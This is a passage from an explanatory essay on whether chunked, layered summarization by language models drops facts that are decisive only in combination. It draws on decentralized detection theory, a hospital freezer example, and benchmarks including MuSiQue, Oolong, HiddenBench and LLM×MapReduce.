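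A summarizer that keeps whatever is unusual takes advantage of this. It would probably keep the outage, but not the routine record of batch 41's location. A list of locations doesn't compress well, but it is short. Recording which of ten freezers held each of 50 batches takes about 166 bits, or a few lines of text. But the archive also contains staff rotas, cleaning logs, delivery times and many other routine records, any of which could turn out to matter. A summarizer with a good idea of what causes vaccine recalls could rule most of them out. How far the bounds apply to a real review therefore depends largely on how well the summarizer can predict what the other chunks might contain.

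### The right standard depends on the other readers

When a fact is informative by itself, a summarizer can tell which way it points, but how strong the fact must be to belong in the summary still depends on what the other summarizers pass on.

Engineers studied this problem as decentralized detection, in which several sensors each send a short message to a centre that must choose between hypotheses. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended standard detection theory to this setting. If the observations are conditionally independent, each sensor's best rule is to send an alarm when the likelihood ratio of its observation passes a threshold. The thresholds depend on each other, so no sensor can work out its best threshold alone.

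Suppose 1% of companies are fraudulent, and the auditor investigates a company only if two readers both flag it. One reader's flag then affects the auditor's decision only when the other reader has also flagged the company.

- If the other reader flags every company, its flag carries no information. The first reader should flag only evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99, which is enough to justify an investigation alone.
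- If the other reader flags half of fraudulent companies and 0.5% of honest ones, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 100. The first reader should then flag anything with a ratio above 0.99, including evidence that is almost neutral.

A fact with a likelihood ratio of 2 should therefore be reported in one organization but not in the other, even though the prior is the same. In the second case, the reader flags a company even though it would put the chance of fraud at 2%. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, warns that the best messages may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". Telling each summarizer to decide whether its chunk contains evidence of fraud can therefore produce worse results than telling it to report anything that would matter if another reader were suspicious.

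Finding the best rules gets much harder when the observations are not conditionally independent. Suppose each of two sensors has 20 possible readings. If the observations are conditionally independent, each sensor has only 21 threshold rules, which gives 441 pairs to compare. Otherwise the best rule may not be a threshold, and there are 2⁴⁰ pairs of rules, over a trillion. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that choosing the best one-bit messages is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is still NP-complete when the two observations together would settle the answer with certainty, as jointly decisive evidence does.

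Tsitsiklis and Athans concede that this is a worst-case result, and that a method's average performance may matter more in practice. They also suggest making the problem easier by letting the observers send more than they need to. The extra messages may not improve the final decision, but they can greatly reduce the work of finding the optimal rule. For layered summarization, this is an argument for writing longer summaries rather than choosing ever more carefully what to keep.

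### How losses add up across layers

In layered summarization, a fact must be kept at more than one step. Suppose a model summarizes the hospital's 30 chunk summaries in six groups of five, and the aggregator combines the six results. The freezer facts are in chunks 2, 14 and 27, which belong to the first, third and sixth groups. They first appear together in the final merge, so each must be kept in both its chunk summary and its group summary without the other two facts beside it.

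If a fact survives each layer with probability p, and every survival is independent of the others, then

probability that k facts all survive L layers = pᵏᴸ

If each of two summarization layers independently keeps each fact 90% of the time, three facts that matter only in combination will all reach the aggregator only 53% of the time (0.9^6).

| Chance that a fact survives one layer | All three arrive after two layers | All three arrive after three layers |
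|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 91% |
| 90% | 53% | 39% |
| 70% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.002% |

These rates are illustrative, and real ones would differ from fact to fact. Suppose the outage survives each layer 90% of the time, the spoilage time 30% and the batch's location 10%. All three then survive two layers 0.07% of the time, the same as if each had a 30% chance per layer. If the outage always survived, this would rise only to 0.09%, but raising the location's chance from 10% to 90% would bring it to 6%. Making summarizers better at keeping striking facts therefore helps little if they still drop the dull ones.

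Assuming independence probably makes these numbers too low. A single instruction to keep storage and equipment records could preserve all three facts. If the three always survived or vanished together at each layer, they would reach the aggregator 81% of the time at a 90% survival rate per layer. A fact that stood out in one layer may also stand out in the next. If every fact that survived the first layer also survived the second, all three would arrive 2.7% of the time at a 30% rate, instead of 0.07%. But a group summary has to fit five summaries into the space of one, so the second layer may drop a larger share of the facts than the first.

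Cumulative weak evidence can withstand some loss. The auditor needs only seven of the eight signs of fraud. If each sign has a 90% chance of surviving each of two layers, at least seven arrive 53% of the time, while all eight arrive only 19% of the time. If each layer passes on a verdict instead of the signs themselves, even a large amount of weak evidence may not be enough. *Distributed detection by a large team of sensors in tandem* considers a chain of decision makers, each of whom adds an observation and passes one bit to the next. As the chain grows, the chance of a wrong final answer goes to zero only if a single observation can be arbitrarily strong evidence. If no sign has a likelihood ratio above 2, the chance of error doesn't approach zero, however many people contribute.

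The risk of losing related facts depends on how many layers they pass through before they appear together. If the three freezer reports were in chunks 11, 14 and 15, they would all belong to the third group, and the model summarizing that group could infer that batch 41 had spoiled. Each fact would then have to survive only one layer on its own. If each fact had a 90% chance of surviving that layer, all three would survive 73% of the time. With a 30% chance each, all three would survive 2.7% of the time. The group summary could then report a spoiled batch, which any later summarizer would identify as important.

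## Do language models that read in chunks lose such evidence?

A layered review can give a wrong answer for several reasons, so the wrong answer alone isn't evidence that summarizers dropped jointly decisive facts. To find the cause, an experimenter has to run the same case in several ways.

### What a valid test needs

To use the freezer archive as a test case, the experimenter first gives a model only the three reports that matter. This model, the full-information reader, has to conclude that the hospital must recall batch 41. If it can't, the reasoning is too hard for the model, and splitting the archive isn't the cause of later failures.

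Next, 30 readers each get one chunk and the question. None of them should do better than a reader with no documents. If one does, its chunk contains evidence that is useful by itself, and the case is a poor test of joint evidence.

The aggregator also needs a separate test, in which someone who knows the answer writes ideal summaries that mention the three facts among the routine ones. If the aggregator fails on these, it has a reasoning problem. If it succeeds on them but fails on the real summaries, the summarizers lost something it needed. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases with the three reports, 90% with ideal summaries and 55% with real ones. Then about 5 points of the loss come from combining the summaries and 35 from what the summarizers dropped or distorted.

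A model that reads all 300 reports at once is also a useful comparison, but it can't replace the reader who gets only three. The model has to find the facts among hundreds of others, so it may fail because the text is long, even if the reasoning is easy.

### Questions that one passage could answer

Researchers once hoped to use "multi-hop" questions as ready-made tests, because the question writers meant each answer to require facts from several passages. HotpotQA, a 2018 collection, pairs each question with the two Wikipedia paragraphs supposedly needed to answer it and eight irrelevant ones.

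A result on HotpotQA shows why the one-part readers matter. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model that read each paragraph separately and took its answer from whichever one seemed most likely to contain it. The model scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The best systems at the time, which could combine paragraphs, scored about 70.

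One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve was set up to protect. In theory, answering it takes two paragraphs, one that says the animal is the bonobo and another that says people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader could find the name without knowing anything about the reserve.

People could take the same shortcut. On 200 questions meant to require linking two paragraphs, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82 with one of the two needed paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues sorted 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 required both. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs offered no strong competing answer. Another 26 contained redundant clues, 8 were designed to need only one paragraph, and 4 had faulty answers.

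Questions that compared two things were a better test of combining evidence. The one-paragraph model did little better than chance on questions such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Like the order form and the delivery note, the two birth dates are decisive only together. But this question names both people, so every summarizer could identify which dates to keep.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, a collection of questions designed to block these shortcuts. They joined two simple questions when the answer to one appeared in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" became "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

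To check that the link mattered, they deleted the linking name from the later question and had trained models try to answer it from the right paragraph and nine others. They rejected questions that the models could still answer too well, which left only 26.5% of the later questions. They also took the irrelevant paragraphs from those that answered other questions in the pool, so that models couldn't identify the right paragraph by its style.

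A model limited to one paragraph scored 32 on MuSiQue, compared with 65 on HotpotQA. Without the filter for missing links, it would have scored 59. Some shortcuts probably remained. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the check on the finished validation questions with newly trained models, about a fifth of the later questions failed it.

They also paired each question with a second version that had the same wording but came with paragraphs missing one of the needed facts. A model earned credit only if it identified which version was answerable and answered it correctly. On these pairs, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 36 to 2.

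A similar test of layered summarization could use pairs of archives like those of the two hospitals that kept batch 41 in different freezers. A system that always recommends a recall would be correct for half of the archives but would get no pair entirely right.

*Compositional Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper on training models to solve problems in steps, still evaluates them on MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions. But MuSiQue's filters relied on models from around 2020, and a current model may know from its training who succeeded Sam Nujoma. Anyone using MuSiQue to study lost evidence should therefore repeat the one-paragraph and no-paragraph tests with the model under study. Questions written by language models need the same care, because they can look complex without requiring several sources (*BRIEF*, 2024).

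Even a question that passes these checks may be easier than the freezer case, because its wording usually points to the first piece of evidence. A summarizer asked about the first President of Namibia can identify a paragraph on Namibian presidents as relevant, but the hospital's question doesn't mention freezers.

### Why scoring one fact at a time misses the loss

Many automatic measures of summary quality can't detect joint loss, even when the test cases are sound. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) compared ways to check whether a summary is faithful, meaning that its source supports its claims. They recommend scoring every sentence against each source document separately, keeping each sentence's highest score, and averaging those scores.

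This keeps the verdicts from changing with the order of the documents, as they do when the judging model gets all the documents at once. The method is only slightly less accurate. It agreed with human judgments 63.3% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a judge with the full input, on a measure where chance is 50%.

For the hospital, however, the method could give the worse summary a higher score. A summary that omits all three freezer facts gets full marks if the rest is accurate. One that correctly says batch 41 spoiled may lose marks, because no single report supports that sentence. Wan and colleagues found that merging summaries in layers made them less faithful, but they measured the accuracy of what remained, not how many needed facts were lost.

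Measures of completeness have a similar weakness if they weight all facts equally. On a checklist of 100 facts, a summary that omits only the three about the freezer scores 97%. A summary half as long might score 50% and still contain all three. Grading the final decision avoids this problem if the test includes archives where the right decision depends on the combination of facts.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

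Xu and colleagues ran six tasks, which allow a direct comparison between reading in chunks and reading everything. For inputs of 128,000 tokens, they varied the chunk size from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

In each run, the same model read the chunks and combined the results, following the planning model's instructions. The table gives scores for two models that could also read the whole input. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with a reference text for the summaries and open questions, and accuracy for everything else.

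| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole input | GPT-4o-mini, best chunk size | Llama 3.1 70B, whole input | Llama 3.1 70B, best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarize a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
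| Name a masked character | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The largest gains came on the two tasks where the instructions could specify exactly what to pass upward. In the lookup task, every reader knew the key, and a single entry contained the answer. These gains are evidence that long inputs confused the models, but they have little to do with joint evidence.

The question-answering results are more relevant, because Xu and colleagues describe those tasks as requiring multi-hop reasoning, and chunking still helped. On the open questions, GPT-4o-mini did better with chunks than with the whole input at every chunk size except the smallest. Llama beat its whole-input score of 0.56 only with chunks of 16,000 tokens, and scored 0.44 with the smallest chunks and 0.41 with the largest.

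Choosing the best of seven chunk sizes after seeing the results gives chunking an advantage, but a team could find a good size in advance. On the open questions, testing each size on just five documents led to the same final score as the full search.

Several things could explain the gain on questions of this kind. The needed facts may have been in the same chunk, or each reader may have used the question to choose which facts to keep. Some questions may have been answerable from one passage, as some in HotpotQA are. Or splitting may have lost some joint evidence but prevented even more of the mistakes that models make over a long input. Without results for readers of a single chunk, we can't tell which explanation is right, so the gain isn't good evidence that chunking preserves jointly decisive facts.

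Dependence between chunks should matter most in character inference, the task of naming the masked character. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens to 0.17 with chunks of 64,000, as we would expect if clues help more when they appear in the same chunk. GPT-4o-mini's score varied much less, between 0.12 and 0.18.

But both models also failed more than 80% of the time when they read the whole script. So the task doesn't meet the requirement that a reader with all the information succeeds, and chunking couldn't have lowered the success rate by much. Using a stronger model that can solve the task from the full script would make a much better test.

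Xu and colleagues attribute most of the loss in character inference to the task part of their formula, which comes from dependence between chunks. They couldn't measure that part directly, so they infer this by comparing chunked scores with whole-input scores. They also didn't test the aggregator on ideal summaries, and a poor aggregator or unsuitable instructions could produce the same pattern.

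In one of their own examples, a multiple-choice question about what people plan to wear to a graduation, the planning model instructed each chunk reader to report only details relevant to one specific option, without specifying which. A reader that followed this instruction would discard evidence for the other three options, even if it was decisive by itself. The chunk readers' answers also lacked fixed fields like those used in LLM×MapReduce, a similar system.

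Overlapping the chunks didn't solve the problem either. With Llama, a 1,000-token overlap left the character inference score at 0.07 for chunks of 16,000 tokens and 0.05 for chunks of 4,000. On the open questions, the score with the larger chunks fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and summary scores moved slightly up or down. Overlap can put two facts from either side of a boundary in the same chunk, but it can't bring together the freezer reports, which are in chunks 2, 14 and 27.

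Much of the benefit arose because the models, which date from 2024, handled long inputs badly. With current models, the benefit would probably be smaller, but much of the loss of joint evidence would remain.

### Does a longer context window solve the problem?

If one model reads the whole archive, no summarizer has to predict which facts another reader will need. This avoids losing evidence by splitting the archive, but the model still has to find the relevant facts and combine them.

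*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which the answer depends on much of the input. In the synthetic half, the model reads a long list of short texts, such as phone messages or film reviews, each with a date and user number. It has to classify them and answer questions about the totals, such as which label is most common or how the mix changed after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of people playing the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many times the players rolled dice.

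| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 32,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

The models mostly had trouble picking out the relevant items and adding them up, rather than classifying the texts. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct label for every text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain didn't grow consistently with length.

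Some of the decline came from models that gave no answer. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the synthetic questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% but got 52.8% of those right, so its low score reflects refusals more than wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room while reasoning on 45% of questions at that length. Users still get no answer in these cases, but the failures are weak evidence of whether a model can combine facts.

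Newer models do better on the test but have not solved it. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 64% of 50 synthetic Oolong questions when it read the 128,000-token inputs directly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the same model at 91.5% on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right one among several similar passages in a long conversation. These scores come from different tests, and the survey mixes vendors' scores with independent ones. Still, the gap fits Yen and colleagues' finding that models locate facts much better than they track and combine them.

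GPT-5.6 Sol did better with tools than when it read the input directly. With mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands on files, it answered 86% of questions correctly at an average cost of $0.22 each, compared with 64% and $0.69 for direct reading. A recursive setup, in which the model calls models on parts of the input, reached 78% but cost $3.70 per question. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 64% and 86% is 11 correct answers. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports the same order for GPT-5 on inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 59% for reading everything, 64% for a recursive setup and 72% for a coding agent.

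These gains are possible partly because the synthetic half of Oolong is easy to split. To count spam messages, for example, each chunk reader can return one number and a program can add them. Every message counts the same way whatever the other chunks contain, so no reader has to predict which items will matter. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a system could label the texts one by one and calculate the answer from the labels. A high score from reading in chunks would therefore give no reason to expect the same system to keep the location of batch 41.

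Splitting can introduce errors even on a task like this. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a model to divide long inputs and merge the results. It found that errors in labelling the parts and errors in merging both compounded as the synthetic Oolong inputs got longer.

The transcripts are harder to divide because players return to earlier events and sometimes revise them, so a reader may need an earlier conversation to interpret a later one. When Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 search the transcripts for relevant lines instead of reading them in full, its score fell by about 16 points with one episode and 18 with two. The questions often depend on dozens of separate events, so the drop may come from missing some of those events as well as from losing the connections between them.

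A model that reads everything can struggle for reasons other than length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the tasks harder in other ways. The models tested included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several models did well on the easier versions, but performance fell sharply for all of them as difficulty increased. A model with a context window large enough for every freezer report may therefore still fail to connect three of them.

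### How much of this evidence concerns joint facts?

Most of these experiments measure general performance on long texts. Only a few check the conditions that would isolate jointly decisive evidence.

| Test | Does a reader with all the facts succeed? | Do readers of one part fail? | Does the aggregator get ideal summaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Mostly: people scored 87 | Often not: people scored 82 | No |
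| MuSiQue | Mostly: people scored 78 | Mostly: a one-paragraph model scored 32 | No |
| Xu and colleagues, open questions | Only partly: 0.23 and 0.56 | Not tested | No |
| Xu and colleagues, character inference | No: 0.19 and 0.18 | Not tested | No |
| Oolong, synthetic half | On short inputs, but much less at 128,000 tokens | Not tested, and parts can be counted separately | Partly: one version supplied the labels |
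| Chu and Shen, matching products to orders | Yes | Yes | Yes: the model received the exact specifications |

Chu and Shen's small experiments, which use invented orders and products, come closest to meeting all the conditions. In the matching test, however, the agents sent probabilities, so the test doesn't measure whether a summarizer would have kept the specifications. In the lookup test, models had to choose facts blind and usually left out the right one, but they chose rows from an artificial table rather than summarizing reports.

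There is good evidence that facts decisive only in combination can be lost and that models have trouble combining information in long texts. However, none of these experiments measures how often a current model drops such facts when it summarizes ordinary documents. HiddenBench comes closer to the right design because it divides the facts behind a decision among several models, but those models can exchange messages before they decide.

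## Does it help if the readers of different parts can talk to each other?

In layered summarization, the reader of chunk 2 never learns what the reader of chunk 14 found. If the two could talk, one might mention that freezer 3 had lost power, and the other might reply that batch 41 was inside it. In experiments with people and with language models, conversation usually helps, but groups often decide before anyone has mentioned the facts that matter.

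### Hidden profiles in human groups

Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a decision problem where the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, but the facts that only one member each has, taken together, favour the right one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, since eight of the 16 facts about him were positive and four were negative, while each rival had four positive and four negative.

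In one condition, every student read all the facts. In another, each student read all four of A's negative facts but only two of his eight positive ones, a different two for each student. Each also read all four of B's positive facts but only one of B's negative ones. A therefore looked worse than B to every member, although the group together had all the facts. A third condition divided the facts so that members would disagree about B and C, because Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to make the discussion more thorough.

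When everyone had read everything, 83% of groups chose candidate A, but fewer than a quarter did in each of the other two conditions. Groups tended to settle on whichever candidate had the most support before they started talking.

A's good qualities are cumulative evidence. Each one counts slightly in his favour by itself, so a member who knew one had some reason to mention it. Stasser and Titus suggest two reasons why members might not. One is that people argue for the option they already prefer and bring up facts that support it. The other is that a fact is less likely to come up when fewer members know it. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance of coming up, and a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. If the answer depends on four facts and each member knows a different one, the chance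 that all four come up is less than 1%.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making*, combined the results of 65 studies. Groups mentioned about two standard deviations more shared facts than unshared ones. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were about eight times less likely to find the right option than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

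Discussing shared facts may do little harm in itself. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They discussed shared facts more than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how good their decisions were.

Experiments suggest that almost half of human groups would still fail even if every relevant fact came out, because members judge new facts in light of the option they already prefer. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore treats discussing information and processing it as separate tasks, both of which a group has to do well.

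### The same test for language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the hidden profile into a test for language models, called HiddenBench. In one of its tasks, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can reach West City by a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, and North Hill by road or on foot. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there, so North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each leader has one further fact:

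- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the facts about the truck and the fire together mean that the tunnel is unusable. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach. Each pair is chained, like the freezer reports. A truck heading for a tunnel is routine news until someone mentions the fire, and if any one of the four facts is missing, the case against either the bridge or the tunnel is incomplete.

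HiddenBench has 65 tasks of this kind. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and selected the other 57 from 200 candidates generated by GPT-4.1. They kept a candidate only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one agent's share. They didn't test whether two or three of the private facts were enough, so some tasks may depend on fewer facts than intended.

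Across 15 models, agents that discussed facts divided among them were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, scoring 67.1%, against 98.1% with all the facts. Discussion made no difference for GPT-5 Nano. Several versions of GPT-5 did well with full information but were hardly better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

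Li and colleagues also recruited 96 people for the three tasks they had written themselves. Groups of four chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for a correct answer.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed a little over half the gap for people and just under a third for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because it rests on only 24 human groups and three tasks.

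Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. With GPT-4.1, it raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six, and less than 1 in groups of seven. The decline isn't steady, and each of the three largest sizes was tested on only five tasks, different for each size. Larger groups also had more private facts to share, so the smaller gains may come from the number of facts needed rather than the number of agents. Either would be a problem for a review with 30 chunks.

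### Getting the facts into the open

Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after fifteen, then fell to 13.3% after twenty. Telling the agents that others might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Instructing one agent in four to disagree with the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2%, but the same instruction reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

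Li and colleagues then tried three stronger interventions on 18 tasks. The first was full disclosure, where each agent's first message automatically included everything it knew. The second added a secretary agent, which summarized the others' messages after each round. The third was a two-stage protocol. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted.

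| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Two-stage protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Full disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | Not tested |

The scores for ordinary discussion are low compared with other results on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark, and GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the 58 tasks for four agents. The 18 tasks may have been unusually hard, and the two-stage protocol probably produces a smaller gain on the benchmark as a whole. But the scores with full disclosure are high by any comparison, which shows that these models could combine the facts once they had them.

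The protocol's success also suggests that agents can choose well which facts to state when asked in the right way. In the evacuation task, each agent has seven shared facts and one private one, and it states at most four facts in two rounds. If each agent picked four at random, it would state its private fact half the time, and all four private facts would be stated only 6% of the time. For all four to be stated 80% of the time, each agent would have to state its own about 95% of the time. Asking for a reason against the leading option may have helped, since the private facts are the ones that count against it. Agents could also see which facts others had stated, so they didn't need to repeat them.

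### How far this carries over to summaries

Full disclosure is easy in HiddenBench because the whole evacuation case consists of eleven short facts. For the hospital, it would require passing all 300 reports to the aggregator, which a length limit rules out when chunks are large. The result is still useful because it means a summary with the right few facts would probably be enough, but the reader of chunk 2 can't learn from it which facts those are.

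The secretary is closer to an aggregator, since it can only pass on what an agent has already mentioned. That would explain why it helped GPT-4.1 so little. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much more, possibly because a list of known facts made it easier for an agent to notice that its own fact was missing.

HiddenBench is an imperfect comparison for layered summarization. It gives every agent the same misleading story, so they all start with the same wrong answer and have to talk each other out of it. Chunk readers usually share no facts beyond the question. But a review can also have a misleading starting point. If batches rarely need recalling, "no recall" is the natural answer until someone finds a reason to doubt it.

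In other ways, the agents' task is much easier than a summarizer's. Each agent has to consider only a handful of facts, all about the three places it must choose between, and one of those facts is the one the group needs. The reader of chunk 2 has to choose among the details of ten reports. Unlike the HiddenBench agents, it knows that no other reader has seen its material, but that is true of everything in the chunk, so it doesn't help the reader choose.

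### When combining is the hard part

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about where groups fail. They took 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, and divided the data among 2 to 100 agents. They tested three open-weight models, and the average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

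The agents were good at working out whom to contact. For example, when 20 of them had to find the largest number, they efficiently sent nearly all their messages to one agent. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often acquire enough information but can't turn it into a correct answer.

Their own data are more mixed. They sorted the failures in about 300 runs, some of which failed in more than one way. The most common failure, in 37% of the runs, was that agents answered before hearing from enough of the others. One agent had contacted only 28 of 100. In 30%, the agents ended with different answers, and in 29%, they had all the data but still calculated wrongly.

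Liu and colleagues also rely on the gap between partial and full success. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for partial correctness but 62% for success. However, any answer close enough to the right one earned partial credit on those tasks, so an agent that had missed a few messages could still earn it.

Combining information was harder here than in HiddenBench. On the tasks that required the most exchange, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data succeeded 80% of the time when the data was sized for two agents, but 27% of the time when it was sized for fifty. Fifty agents working together never succeeded. As groups of DeepSeek agents grew from 2 to 100, the average number of messages from one agent to another fell from 2.8 to 0.14, while the text they produced per round grew about ninetyfold.

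### Steering the conversation

In August 2026, Babu, Kaur and colleagues used the HiddenBench tasks again in *Consilience*, this time with a controller that directs the discussion. After each message, every agent reports the probability it assigns to each option. The controller uses these reports, along with signs of repetition and new evidence, to choose its next step. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, or it can bring in an agent that has said little.

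On average across 12 open-weight models, groups that took turns were right 26% of the time, while groups with a controller that followed a few fixed rules were right 83% of the time. Agents that received all the facts and voted without discussion scored about 70%. The problem persists in newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 43% with turn-taking, 95% with all the facts and 100% with the rule-based controller.

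A group with divided facts could beat agents that had all the facts because those agents voted immediately, while the group had several rounds to explain what each fact ruled out. Babu and colleagues also removed each type of request the controller made, one at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points without requests directed at quiet agents, 3.8 without requests for new facts, and 1.2 without challenges. It didn't change without requests to explain disagreements. These differences amount to only a few tasks out of 65, but they suggest that bringing out facts mattered more than arguing about them.

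Part of the improvement may come simply from labeling the private facts. *Consilience* lists an agent's private facts separately in the prompt and tells the agent that only it can see them, whereas HiddenBench mixes private and shared facts in one shuffled list. If the turn-taking groups had no such labels, the comparison overstates how much the controller helps.

The controller also has a statistical guarantee, but it applies to the controller's own measure of how well the discussion is going, and Babu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't ensure a correct answer. The guarantee requires trying out every possible request before each turn. Without that step, the rule-based controller still averaged 82% on the same 12 models.

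### Why the studies disagree about the cause

A group has to pick out the right facts and then combine them, and the two tests differ in which job is harder. In HiddenBench, an agent doesn't know which of its facts the others lack, but sharing a few sentences is enough to settle the answer. In Silo-Bench, agents know which facts matter, because an instruction to sort a list makes it clear that every number counts. But they then have to gather data from up to 99 others, calculate exactly and agree on one answer, so they have many more chances to make mistakes after they start sharing.

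The second benchmark in *Consilience* shows the same contrast within a single study. Three or four travellers with different preferences choose among four travel plans, and the right plan has the highest total when strong preferences count double. Agents with all the facts were right only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Turn-taking groups scored 50%, and the best controller reached 67%. Disclosure alone would have solved very little, because the models had trouble weighing the preferences even when they could see all of them.

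The freezer case is closer to the evacuation, because the difficulty is knowing which facts to mention. A conversation could help because the outage is striking enough for someone to bring up, which would give the reader of chunk 2 a reason to mention batch 41. Readers could start a discussion by bringing up the fire or the dam in the same way. But neither the reader of an order form nor the reader of a delivery note has a reason to speak first. Even in the freezer case, news of the outage would have to reach all 30 readers while they still had their chunks at hand, since nobody knows in advance who has the storage record.

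## Do structured records preserve more than prose summaries?

Chunk readers that can't communicate with each other might still lose less evidence if they filled in structured records instead of writing prose. A structured record is a form with fixed fields, such as facts, reasoning, answer and confidence. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that prose summaries keep broad patterns and discard exact values, edge cases and exceptions first. For example, a summary might keep the finding that a cancer drug works against several enzymes but lose the measurements of how well it works against each.

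### How LLM×MapReduce works

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, built a system around such records. It let a model with an 8,000-token window answer questions about texts of more than 100,000 tokens, without further training. The system works in three stages:

1. **Map.** A model reads each chunk along with the question and fills in a record.
2. **Collapse.** If the records don't all fit in the model's window, the system divides them into groups that do, and the model condenses each group into one record with the same fields. This repeats until everything fits.
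3. **Reduce.** The model reads the remaining records and answers the question.

Each record has four fields:

- **Extracted information:** facts from the chunk that are relevant to the question.
- **Rationale:** the reasoning that leads from those facts to an answer.
- **Answer:** the best answer from this chunk alone.
- **Confidence:** a score out of 5 for how well the chunk supports the answer.

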